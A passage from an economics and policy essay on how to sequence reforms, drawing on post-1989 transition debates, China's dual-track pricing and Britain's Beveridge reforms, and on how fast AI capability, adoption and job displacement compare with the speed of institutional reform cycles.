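The order of reforms can also build support for later ones. Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, advises governments to begin with the parts most likely to please a majority. If the reforms are complementary, voters can't keep the first part alone for long, so they will accept a less popular second part to keep what they gained. In the tax and benefit example, this advice conflicts with minimizing the loss. Changing taxes first gives a score of 7 rather than 6, but detaching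 health insurance from jobs would probably be more popular with people afraid of being laid off.

Roland uses the same reasoning against supporters of rapid reform, who warned both that reforms depend on one another and that a partial reform could get stuck. He thinks these claims are inconsistent, because strong complementarity makes a halfway position unstable. In the example, a country at 7 gains 9 points by going forward and 3 by going back, so it has no reason to stay. But a few people may benefit from staying halfway even though the country as a whole does not. Insurers that sell plans to employers would oppose detaching benefits however much everyone else would gain, and they might be powerful enough to block it.

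Gradual reform can be better than acting at once only if the first part is informative. If the government learns nothing from it, the odds are still even and the expected value is 1 − *d*, where *d* is the loss from delay, which is always worse than acting at once. If the first part reveals the truth with probability *q*, the expected value is 1 + 3*q* − *d*, so gradual reform is better only when *d* is less than 3*q*. A first part that reveals the truth half the time therefore justifies half as much loss from delay as one that always does.

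Early results are especially likely to mislead when reforms are complementary. Changing taxes alone lowers the score from 10 to 7 even if the complete plan would succeed, so a government that only asked whether things had improved would give up on a good plan. It can still learn from the first half if it predicts the result beforehand. A fall to 7 would then be consistent with the plan, while a fall to 4 would count against it. Without such a prediction, supporters can blame any bad result on the missing second half. A government could also start with a part that tests the plan's most doubtful assumption, for example by detaching benefits from jobs in one industry to see whether employers there hire more.

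### How fast AI progress changes the numbers

Delay does more harm when AI displaces workers faster. Suppose the first part of a reform takes two years to produce results, and gradual reform would be better than acting at once by 3 units if waiting did no harm. If each year of waiting does 1 unit of harm, gradual reform is still better by 1. If more people lose their jobs during each year of waiting and the annual harm doubles, acting at once is better by 1.

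But fast progress also makes success less likely, because designers have to guess what kind of economy the reform will operate in. If the chance of success falls from 50 to 25 percent, the largest loss from delay that a government should accept rises from 3 to 4.5. Gradual reform is then the better choice again, even when delay causes a loss of 4. Both options now have a negative expected value, −3 for gradual reform and −3.5 for comprehensive reform. Doing nothing isn't necessarily better, because it also does harm as displacement spreads.

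Grants of shares in AI companies may become harder to undo as the shares rise in value. If this raises the cost of undoing a whole reform from 8 to 12, the highest delay cost a government should accept in order to start with only part of the reform rises from 3 to 5. Starting with one part loses its advantage if that part is as hard to undo as the whole. If undoing the first part costs 6 and undoing the whole costs 8, the government should accept a delay cost of at most 1.

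AI progress can also make the results from the first part of a reform outdated. A two-year trial might show that displaced office workers find new jobs when they keep their health insurance. If AI systems have taken over many of those new jobs by the time the trial ends, the government knows less about the full reform than the results suggest. In the model, this lowers *q*, which favors acting at once, but only because the government would learn little by waiting.

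All of these calculations require a government to estimate the probability that a reform will succeed. Erbas (2002), in *Primer on Reforms in a Second-Best Ambiguous Environment*, argues that large reforms are too rare for anyone to know the odds or even the range of possible outcomes. He thinks this strengthens the case for delaying the doubtful parts until more information is available, as long as waiting does no more harm than reversing them would.

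### Poland and Russia after 1989

The largest test of these theories came with the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. Supporters of rapid reform, known as shock therapy, relied heavily on complementarity. They argued that freeing prices does little good if state monopolies set them, and that private ownership does little good if prices bear no relation to costs.

*How China Escaped Shock Therapy* (Weber 2021) lists four parts of the standard shock therapy package: freeing all prices, privatizing state companies, opening up trade, and controlling inflation through tight budgets and scarce credit. In practice, governments could only free prices and tighten budgets and credit overnight, so shock therapy was a staged plan with a very large first stage. Even David Lipton and Jeffrey Sachs, two leading advocates of the package, noted that Margaret Thatcher had privatized just a few dozen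 state enterprises in Britain during the 1980s, whereas the socialist countries had a vast number.

Poland freed most prices on January 1, 1990. It also cut subsidies, made its currency convertible and opened up to imports, which gave state companies some competition before they had private owners. Output fell by about 18 percent over two years, according to official figures. Growth resumed in 1992, and by 1996 the economy was larger than it had been in 1989. Poland privatized its biggest companies slowly, and most of its farmland had stayed private under communism. Its success is evidence for changing prices, trade and budgets together, but not for changing everything at once.

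Russia lifted almost all price controls on January 2, 1992. Consumer prices rose about 26-fold that year, and inflation stayed high for several more years, although Lipton and Sachs had expected such a measure to cause a single jump in prices. Output fell much further than in Poland. According to Weber, the average real income of the bottom 99 percent of Russians was still lower in 2015 than in 1991.

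Defenders of shock therapy reply that Russia never completed the package. Its central bank lent heavily to state companies in 1992, which undermined the inflation control that was supposed to accompany free prices. This fits the theory of complementarity, in which half of a good plan can be worse than none. But the reply is also a serious criticism of the plan. A plan that works only when complete should be judged partly by how likely it is to be completed, and the Soviet state had just dissolved, so nobody had good reason to expect its successor to carry out every part.

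Vietnam freed prices all at once in 1989 and avoided both hyperinflation and a deep recession. Weber doubts that China could have done the same, partly because southern Vietnam had been part of a planned economy only since 1976, so people there had more recent experience of markets.

Roland recalls that the economics profession as a whole also failed to predict the huge fall in output after countries freed their prices. The planners of these reforms were copying an existing system and could visit countries where it worked, whereas people designing institutions for an economy that needs little human labor have no working example to study.

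### Why studies of many countries disagree

Early comparisons favored fast reform. De Melo, Denizer and Gelb, in *Patterns of Transition from Plan to Market* (1996), studied more than two dozen formerly planned economies and found that the countries that had freed their markets the most had smaller falls in output and recovered sooner.

Later studies questioned whether speed was the cause. Heybey and Murrell's *The Relationship between Economic Growth and the Speed of Liberalization During Transition* (1999) examined the first four years of reform in 26 countries and found no reliable effect of speed after accounting for starting conditions and growth's own effect on reform. Popov's *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism* (2000) compared 28 countries, including China and Vietnam, and attributed most of the differences to how distorted each economy was at the start and how well its state institutions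 held up.

Individual countries show why the results are so sensitive. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development estimated that by 1998 output was about 17 percent above its 1989 level in Poland and about 45 percent below it in Russia. Output was about 40 percent below its 1989 level in Kyrgyzstan, one of the fastest reformers in the former Soviet Union, and only about 10 percent below in Uzbekistan, one of the slowest. But Uzbekistan could export cotton and had less heavy industry to lose, so its mild recession may have had little to do with the pace of its reforms.

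State capacity causes a similar difficulty. A government that can collect taxes and enforce contracts is more likely to carry out a fast reform and also more likely to have a growing economy, whatever its policy. Economic collapse can also lead governments to reverse reforms, which makes countries with bad luck look like countries that reformed too little. With fewer than 30 countries, researchers can't separate all these influences with much confidence.

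Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. *On the speed of economic reform* treats growth, reform and foreign investment as influencing one another, and separates new reforms from those already in place. In its estimates, new reforms reduced growth, while a higher level of past reform increased it. Studies that compare countries by how much they have already reformed will therefore tend to find that reform helps growth, while studies of years of rapid reform will tend to find that it hurts.

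The same paper found that reversals reduced growth. In its simulations, even a fairly small chance of reversal made gradual reform better than sudden reform. A companion simulation, *Gradualism versus Big Bang*, found that short-sighted policymakers favor gradual reform even more, because the costs of sudden reform come before the next election. These results agree with Dewatripont and Roland on the importance of reversal, but they come from economies moving toward a known end point.

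### How China kept the old system running beside the new

China is the hardest case to explain if complementary reforms must happen together. *How Reform Worked in China* (Qian, 2002) reports that China's economy grew by about 9 percent a year over the last 22 years of the twentieth century, without complete liberalization, privatization or democracy. Many economists would have predicted that mixing planning with markets would cause more disruption than either alone.

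China avoided much of that disruption through dual-track pricing. Factories still had to deliver a fixed quota at the planned price, but they could sell anything beyond it at the market price. This system became the official basis of China's price reform in March 1985, according to *Dual-track price system*.

Suppose a steel mill must deliver 100 tons of steel to a machine factory at 500 yuan a ton, and the market price is 900. If the government freed the price, the factory would pay 40,000 yuan more for the same steel and might close. With two tracks, the factory loses nothing because it still gets its 100 tons at 500. If the mill can make another 20 tons at a cost of 700 each, it sells them for 900 and earns an extra 4,000 yuan. The mill uses the market price to decide whether to make each additional ton, just as it would in a full market economy.

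Lau, Qian and Roland argue in *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization* that dual-track reform can make an economy efficient without making anyone worse off, provided the original plan is feasible and the state continues to enforce it. China's leaders also held the size of the plan constant, so the market's share of the economy grew. If a fixed plan covered 80 percent of an economy growing by 9 percent a year, it would cover about 40 percent after eight years and 20 percent after sixteen.

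Bramall, in *Chinese Transition Paths*, objects that this account leaves out the people who bought goods cheaply in the state sector and sold them at market prices. In the example, anyone who could divert a ton of quota steel would make 400 yuan. Bramall traces much of China's wealth inequality to such trades. Factories whose steel was diverted probably lost money, because they had to replace it at the market price of 900 yuan. Lau and colleagues' result holds only to the extent that the state enforces the plan, and officials could profit from the price gap by not enforcing it.

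The method was also hard to abandon. In 1988 Deng Xiaoping tried to move to market prices, but the government retreated after a surge of inflation and panic buying. Weber writes that China twice fully prepared a sudden price reform and then backed out.

Some of China's growth had other causes. More than 70 percent of its workers were in agriculture when the reforms began, and moving people from farms to factories raises output almost automatically. Qian argues that farm reform doesn't explain the success, since most of the growth came from industry and services. That is fair, but those industries drew on a supply of rural labor that Poland and Russia did not have.

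Governments could use two tracks to separate benefits from jobs. Workers with employer health insurance would keep it on the present terms, while anyone who lost a job or started a new one would join a public scheme paid for by taxes on capital. No one would have to give up existing coverage for an untested alternative. The new scheme would grow as people moved into it, so governments could see how it worked before most people depended on it.

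Keeping the old track feasible is difficult. China's plan stayed the same size while the economy grew, so the state could keep honoring it. But AI may shrink the wages that fund some benefits. If employers with fewer workers drop their insurance plans, or if payroll taxes no longer cover the pensions people have earned, the government will have to support the old track with money from the new one. It would need the tax on capital in place before then, even if the rest of the reform could wait.

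## Can institutions correct themselves as fast as AI changes the economy?

A government that tests a reform in stages has to accept some harm while it waits, and the amount depends on how fast AI is changing people's jobs and incomes. That speed is different from how fast the newest systems are improving, which is the subject of most headlines about AI, and from how fast firms are adopting them. So far, capability has improved very fast, business use has grown at a moderate pace, and total employment has hardly changed.

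### What AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, produces the best-known measure of capability and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives AI systems the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts a system's chance of success on a task from the time a person needs to do it. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

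GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The length of the tasks that leading models can complete has doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year. Progress has probably sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

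The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. However, a systematic error in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks which take them 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

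By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the test in November. According to Newsroom America, the new version includes much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, the newest models came close to the required standard, which models a year earlier had clearly missed.

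Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's own researchers hand to AI agents, systems that carry out a job over many steps without help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the gain may have come from researchers learning what to delegate.

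Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these results with the benchmark trend. If the trend continued, the best AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure for real tasks inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure for Google, which would put the real figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. These figures probably understate what the systems can do, because some of the tasks researchers hand over may be badly specified or impossible. But employers also hand out badly specified tasks, so the lower figures are a better guide to when AI can take over a job.

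AI is also helping to build better AI. The Rundown AI reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that models from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and that METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

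### How many firms use it

The US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. The share answering yes rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that growth rate, the share would double in a little under two years. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the share among firms with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7 percent over recent surveys. Because large firms use AI more, the share of workers whose employer uses it is higher than the share of firms that use it. Last winter the two figures were 32 and 18 percent, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*.

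Other surveys find much wider use, but it is often shallow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69 percent of their firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. In *AI and Employment* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok reports that 64 percent of American firms using AI told the Census Bureau they had changed nothing about the business to use it, and just over 1 percent had hired anyone with AI skills.

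### How far jobs and incomes have changed

Very few firms say that AI has changed how many people they employ. According to Tabarrok, when the Census Bureau asked businesses last winter about the previous six months, 95.7 percent reported no effect on total employment, 2.3 percent an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. The answers had been almost the same two years earlier. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5 percent.

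About a tenth of American businesses that use AI say it has taken over tasks that employees used to do, and these firms are moving faster than others. In the latest survey, 7.1 percent of them described the number of tasks as large, compared with 2.4 percent two years earlier. These firms are still a tiny part of the economy, but if AI causes large job losses, the losses will probably begin there.

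AI may already have reduced employment among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Its first version found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed workers of the same age. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to help them do it.

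Critics doubt that AI was the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had overhired during the pandemic, and a change in tax law made software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm, which controls for shocks that affect the whole firm equally, but not for those that affect its programmers more than its cleaners.

Studies using other data found little effect from AI. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, used the government's household survey and found no sign that workers more exposed to AI were more likely to become unemployed. Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of American occupations had been changing slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, but that the faster change began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In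 Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of workers in 11 exposed occupations to official earnings records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects larger than one or two percent on pay or hours.

These results could all be true. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations are a small part of the labor force, so a 13 percent fall in their employment would hardly show in national figures. If the canaries paper is right, firms are adjusting mainly by hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing staff. Someone who never gets a first job can't claim unemployment insurance, so the program would miss much of the early displacement.

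### Will employment start to change as fast as capability?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks governments are already late. He argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. He worries that even the recent burst of policy activity is at least a year behind. Anthropic would benefit if customers and investors believed its products will soon be this powerful, though Amodei also warns that these products could cause lasting job loss. He concedes that laws written a few years ago would probably have been badly aimed, because nobody knew what form AI's effects would take.

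The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the opposite case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from their adoption. They argue that adoption is slow because organizations have to change how they work, and because law and caution limit use where mistakes are dangerous. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little for decades, until they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. On this view, governments have decades for small corrections to work.

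The Census figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better so far, especially the 64 percent of adopters who changed nothing. But the precedent of electrification could fail because an AI agent that can do a day's skilled work may be able to map a firm's procedures, write the new software and train the staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory. The agent still could not take legal responsibility for a mistake or persuade a hospital board to accept the risk, so adoption may speed up much more in some industries than in others.

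Slow adoption can also produce sudden job losses. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that most of the loss of routine American jobs since the mid-1980s happened in or around recessions, although the technology behind it had spread gradually. Firms that now use AI without changing how they are organized may reorganize in the next downturn, perhaps many at once.

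Economists and AI experts disagree mostly about these later stages. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked several groups for predictions in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), and found that the disagreement came more from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy than from different views of how fast AI will improve. The typical economist expected AI to improve a great deal and growth to stay near its historical rate. Asked to assume very rapid progress, economists predicted that labor force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) would fall from about 62 percent now to about 55 percent in 2050, and attributed roughly half of the fall to AI. That would be a large change, but AI's part of it averages about 0.15 percentage points a year. A government could keep up with that through ordinary reforms, but probably not if the same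 losses came in five years.

### How long a reform takes

The reform cycle begins when someone notices a problem, and how quickly that happens depends on the statistics. Figures on AI use arrive quickly. According to Willison, businesses answered the Census Bureau's questions from October 5 to 18, and the Bureau published the results on October 22. Figures on AI's effects take much longer. The Bureau has asked how AI affected total employment only twice, two years apart. The government's main survey of displaced workers also runs every two years, and its results come out about seven months later, so someone who loses a job just after one survey may not appear in the published figures for two and a half years.

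Changes to survey questions can make a trend hard to follow. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about the use of AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function. This raised the measured rate of use and made later figures not directly comparable with earlier ones. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order.

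The time needed to decide varies most. Congress enlarged unemployment benefits within weeks of the pandemic's start, but it left the federal minimum wage unchanged from 1997 to 2007.

A program that needs new administrative systems takes years to deliver benefits. Washington State passed a paid family and medical leave law in July 2017 and began collecting premiums in January 2019. Workers could first claim benefits in January 2020, two and a half years after the law passed. A new wage insurance program would need similar systems to collect contributions, verify past and present pay, and handle appeals.

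Evaluating a reform can take longer than all the steps before it. Congress created wage insurance for older workers displaced by trade in 2002. In a careful evaluation published in 2024, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and that the program roughly paid for itself. The wider trade program had already stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, after Congress let it lapse.

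If an institution took a year and a half to notice a problem, two years to decide on a response, two and a half to deliver it and two to evaluate it, the full cycle would last eight years. A cycle that began when ChatGPT appeared would now be half finished.

Governments could save time at some stages. They can add questions to existing surveys, build payment systems before they need them, and collect evaluation data from the first day. They can also use AI to analyze records and process claims. But AI can't make rival parties agree, and it takes at least a year to find out whether displaced workers keep their new jobs for a year, even in a trial.

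### Why legislatures wait and then move a long way

The decision stage tends to produce long periods with little change and occasional large shifts. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1993) explains mainly through limited attention why policies stay stable for long periods and then change abruptly. A legislature can deal seriously with only a few issues at a time, so it leaves most policies to specialists in committees, agencies and interest groups, who share an understanding of the subject and make small adjustments. Evidence of a problem builds up without much effect while outsiders pay no attention. Then a crisis, or a new way of describing the issue, draws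 in new people. They take the matter to other committees, courts or state governments, and the old arrangement can collapse within a few years. In American nuclear power, for example, a small group of supporters controlled policy in the 1950s, when the public associated the technology with progress, and lost control after opponents persuaded people to associate it with danger.

Rules that make it hard to pass a law add to the effect by blocking moderate changes until enough pressure builds to force a large one. Jones and Baumgartner later tested this on US federal budgets in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). If governments responded in proportion to new information, yearly changes in spending on different programs would roughly form a bell curve. The actual budgets had far more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more huge ones than a bell curve would. The minimum wage shows the pattern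 on a small scale. After ten years without an increase, Congress raised it by 41 percent in three steps.

This is a problem for both sides of the dispute over reform. Lindblom hoped that a rapid series of small steps could transform a society, but legislatures seldom sustain one. Supporters of comprehensive reform can expect an occasional chance to pass a large plan, but they can't choose when it comes, and the theory doesn't predict when it will. A plan for AI may therefore wait years for a vote and then become law within weeks, by which time the economy it was designed for may have changed beyond recognition.

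### A simple model of the gap

A simple hypothetical model illustrates how the length of the reform cycle matters. Suppose officials could measure the gap between what institutions do and what conditions require, for instance as the number of people per thousand who need help that no program provides. The gap grows by *d* points a year, and every *T* years a reform removes a share *k* of it.

If the gap just before one reform is *G*, the reform leaves (1 − *k*)*G*, and the gap then grows by *dT* before the next reform. It stops rising from one cycle to the next when

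*G* = (1 − *k*)*G* + *dT*

which gives

*G* = *dT*/*k*

Suppose the gap grows by 2 points a year and each reform removes half of it. With a five-year cycle, the gap before successive reforms is 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, and it settles at 20. With a one-year cycle, it settles at 4, a fifth of the size, simply because reforms of the same strength come more often. Incremental reformers are relying on this effect, but it also makes long cycles dangerous. With an eight-year cycle, the gap would settle at 32.

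The ceiling exists only if *d* stays constant. Suppose instead that *d* doubles every year, from 2 to 4, 8, 16 and 32. A government that removes half of the gap each year then faces gaps of 2, 5, 10.5, 21.25 and about 43. A government that removes the whole gap each year still faces a gap of 32 points before its fifth reform. To stop the gap from growing, it would have to halve the time between reforms each time *d* doubled, from a year to six months to three months, which no legislature could do for long.

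Harm to workers can't double forever, because the number of workers is finite. The doubling of AI's task lengths also doesn't mean that *d* is doubling, and the employment figures suggest that *d* is still small. But new technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. The danger is the fast middle period, which lasts several years. A government that began an eight-year cycle in the quiet early years could go through that whole period without completing a reform.

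Punctuated equilibrium changes the model so that reform happens when pressure is high enough, rather than on a fixed schedule. Suppose a legislature acts only when the gap reaches 20 points, and passes a law that will remove 20 points after two and a half years of preparation. If the gap grows by 2 points a year, it is 25 when the program starts, and 5 points remain. If it grows by 8 points a year, the legislature acts in a quarter of the time, but preparation takes just as long, so the gap is 40 when the program starts, and 20 points remain.

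Strong corrections overshoot when the data are old. Suppose a wave of layoffs opens a gap of 10 points and then stops, and each year officials try to remove the whole gap shown in figures that are one year old. In the first year the figures show no gap, so they do nothing. In the second they see 10 points and close the gap. In the third the figures still show 10 points, so they expand the programs again and make them 10 points too large. When they see the excess, they cut for too long and reopen the original gap. This cycle repeats every six years. With figures two years old, the swings grow, first to 20 points too much help and then to 40 points too little.

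If the officials remove only a quarter of the measured gap each year, they close it smoothly even with year-old figures. But when conditions keep changing, this caution allows a larger gap. With *d* at 2 and a one-year cycle, the ceiling is 8 points. A government with current figures could safely remove the whole gap every year, which would lower the ceiling to 2. Better statistics are therefore worth more than they seem, because they let a government make large corrections without overshooting. Asking employers every few months how AI has affected their staffing would cost very little compared with any program that depends on the answers.

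### Slowing the technology instead

In the model, halving the speed of change, *d*, shrinks the gap before each reform as much as halving the length of the reform cycle does. A government that can't reform faster might therefore try to slow the rollout of AI.

Slower change hurts fewer people partly because some workers leave their occupations anyway. Dynan and colleagues point out that if demand for a skill falls gradually, some workers retire and new ones choose other fields, so fewer lose their jobs. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 clerks, 40 retire or leave each year, and AI will eventually do all their jobs. If employers automate the work over 5 years, 200 clerks leave by choice and employers lay off the other 800. Over 20 years, 800 leave by choice and employers lay off 200.

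Without government intervention, automation may not proceed at the better speed. In *Inefficient Automation*, the economists Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi study displaced workers who take time to find new work and can't borrow much while they look. A laid-off clerk with no savings needs $1,000 far more today than she will in two years, when she is earning a good wage again. Her former employer discounts the later gains from automation at the market interest rate, which doesn't reflect how short of money she is. Firms therefore automate too fast, even on efficiency grounds alone, without any aim of redistributing income. Beraja and Zorzi find that a government that can't fully relieve the workers' shortage of money should tax automation while these workers move to new jobs. The case for slowing down weakens as social insurance improves, but in their calculations it doesn't disappear even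 when benefits are generous.

Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo reach a similar conclusion in *Optimal Gradualism* (2022). They derive formulas for temporary taxes on new technology or imports. The tax should be highest at the start and fall as workers adjust, and it should be lower where benefits already compensate the people affected. They apply the formulas to the automation of routine jobs, Chinese imports, and Colombia's opening to trade in 1990.

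Delaying automation is expensive when the technology is very productive. Suppose that automating each of the 1,000 clerks' jobs would save $10,000 a year. Taking 20 years instead of 5 delays the average job's automation by seven and a half years, which gives up $75 million in savings, ignoring interest. That is $125,000 for each of the 600 layoffs avoided. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) that American men with steady jobs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over their lifetimes after a mass layoff when unemployment was low, and 2.8 years' earnings when it was high. For a clerk paid $45,000, those losses would be $63,000 and $126,000. When unemployment is low, letting employers automate quickly and compensating every displaced clerk in full would be much cheaper than delay. When unemployment is high, the two policies would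 cost about the same.

That comparison favors compensation only if a government can identify the displaced workers and pay them soon, which is doubtful given the slow reform cycle. A temporary tax on automation could also be slow to pass, since the law would have to define automation. The tax might be hard to end, because companies that compete with AI would lobby to keep it. It would also give an advantage to new firms that never employed clerks and to foreign firms that don't pay it.

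Amodei recommends gentler methods, including tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and says that governments should readily accept the inefficiency. He expects economic growth from AI to cover the cost. These incentives avoid some problems of a tax on automation, since the government doesn't have to decide which software replaces people. But the government would subsidize many jobs that were never at risk, and the incentives would do nothing for people who haven't yet been hired.

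Slowing adoption in general protects people who have jobs better than people looking for their first one. The calculation for the 1,000 clerks works because employers stop replacing those who leave, so young people have to find other occupations. If other occupations are hiring, this is a much smaller loss than being laid off at 50. But if AI is reducing entry-level hiring across many occupations, a slower rollout leaves young workers with the same problem for longer, unless governments use the time to create another route into work.

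## What happened when welfare and labor systems were rebuilt from a plan?

A government that slows automation to gain time still has to use that time to reform its institutions. Three large reforms show how long it takes to turn a written plan into a working system. The Beveridge Report led to national social insurance in Britain after the Second World War, the Hartz reforms changed how Germany treats its unemployed, and Universal Credit merged six British benefits into one.

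| | Beveridge Report | Hartz reforms | Universal Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Problem recognized** | 1930s; official survey from June 1941 | 1990s; agency scandal in early 2002 | Mid-2000s |
| **Plan published** | December 1942 | August 2002 | November 2010 |
| **Became law** | 1945 to 1948 | December 2002 to December 2003 | March 2012 |
| **Full operation** | July 1948 | January 2005 | 2026 (target: October 2017) |
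| **First large correction** | Earnings-related pensions, 1961 | Longer insurance for older workers, 2008 | Restart of the whole project, 2013 |
| **Hard to undo** | Full pensions for people who had contributed little | The merged flat-rate benefit | Closure of the old benefits and their computer systems |

The German plan took about two and a half years to go from publication to full operation, Beveridge's took five and a half, and Universal Credit took more than fifteen.

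### Beveridge and the system of 1948

In June 1941 the government asked a committee chaired by the economist William Beveridge to survey the existing insurance schemes and how they fitted together, according to his *Social Insurance and Allied Services* (1942). By the end of that year he was steering the committee toward a broader plan that assumed a national health service, children's allowances and full employment. According to BritPolitics, a study site, this alarmed ministers so much that they demoted the other members to advisers and made Beveridge the only signatory. The extracts in The National Archives' *Beveridge Report* (1942) include his statement that a revolutionary moment is "a time for revolutions, not for patching".

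Beveridge assembled much of his plan from older parts and called the scheme "a natural development from the past". Employers had owed compensation for workplace injuries since 1897. Compulsory insurance had covered sickness, and unemployment in a few industries, since 1911, and contributory pensions dated from 1925. The new element was a single flat weekly contribution that bought the same flat benefits for people in every kind of job.

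The proposals became the basis of the Attlee government's legislation, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Social Insurance and Allied Services published*. Parliament passed family allowances in 1945, national insurance and the health service in 1946, and a National Assistance Act in 1948. Most of the system successfully began operating on a single day, July 5, 1948.

Politicians had changed Beveridge's plan before it became law. He wanted unemployment benefit to last as long as unemployment did, provided people accepted training, but the law usually stopped it after 30 weeks. He wanted a new state pension that started at 14 shillings a week for a single person and rose to 24 over twenty years, so that contributions could build up first. The government paid 26 shillings from 1946, because few politicians wanted to tell old people to wait until 1965 for the full rate. Ministers also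 dropped his promise that insurance benefits would always be enough to live on.

The dropped promise is one reason why National Assistance, the means-tested aid for people with low incomes and few savings, grew when Beveridge had expected it to shrink to a small safety net. It paid a claimant's actual rent, which the flat insurance benefits did not, so many pensioners with no other income qualified for both. The number of National Assistance payments rose from about 1 million at the end of 1948 to almost 2 million by 1965. The design was partly at fault. Rents varied so much across Britain that no single flat benefit could cover them, as Beveridge knew. And a flat contribution had to be low enough for the worst-paid worker to afford, which limited what the scheme could pay anyone. From 1961 the government charged higher earners more and gave them a pension supplement in return.

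The plan also included nothing for people who worked but were still poor. Britain had no in-work benefits in 1948, according to *From disaster to completion*, a history of Universal Credit for the Institute for Government (Timmins, 2026). By the 1960s some families with a low-paid worker were worse off than they would have been on benefits. In 1970 the minister Keith Joseph introduced a small cash supplement for such families as a "temporary measure". Over the next forty years, his successors enlarged and replaced it.

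Small steps could probably have widened coverage as Beveridge did, since governments had been extending insurance to new groups for thirty years. Removing the private "approved societies" that administered health insurance was harder. Some paid much better benefits than others for the same contribution, and a minority of a royal commission had recommended removing them in 1926, but they were still there in 1942. The interest groups Lindblom called watchdogs were protecting the existing arrangement. The war gave the government a rare chance to overrule them, much as punctuated equilibrium would predict.

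### Germany's Hartz reforms

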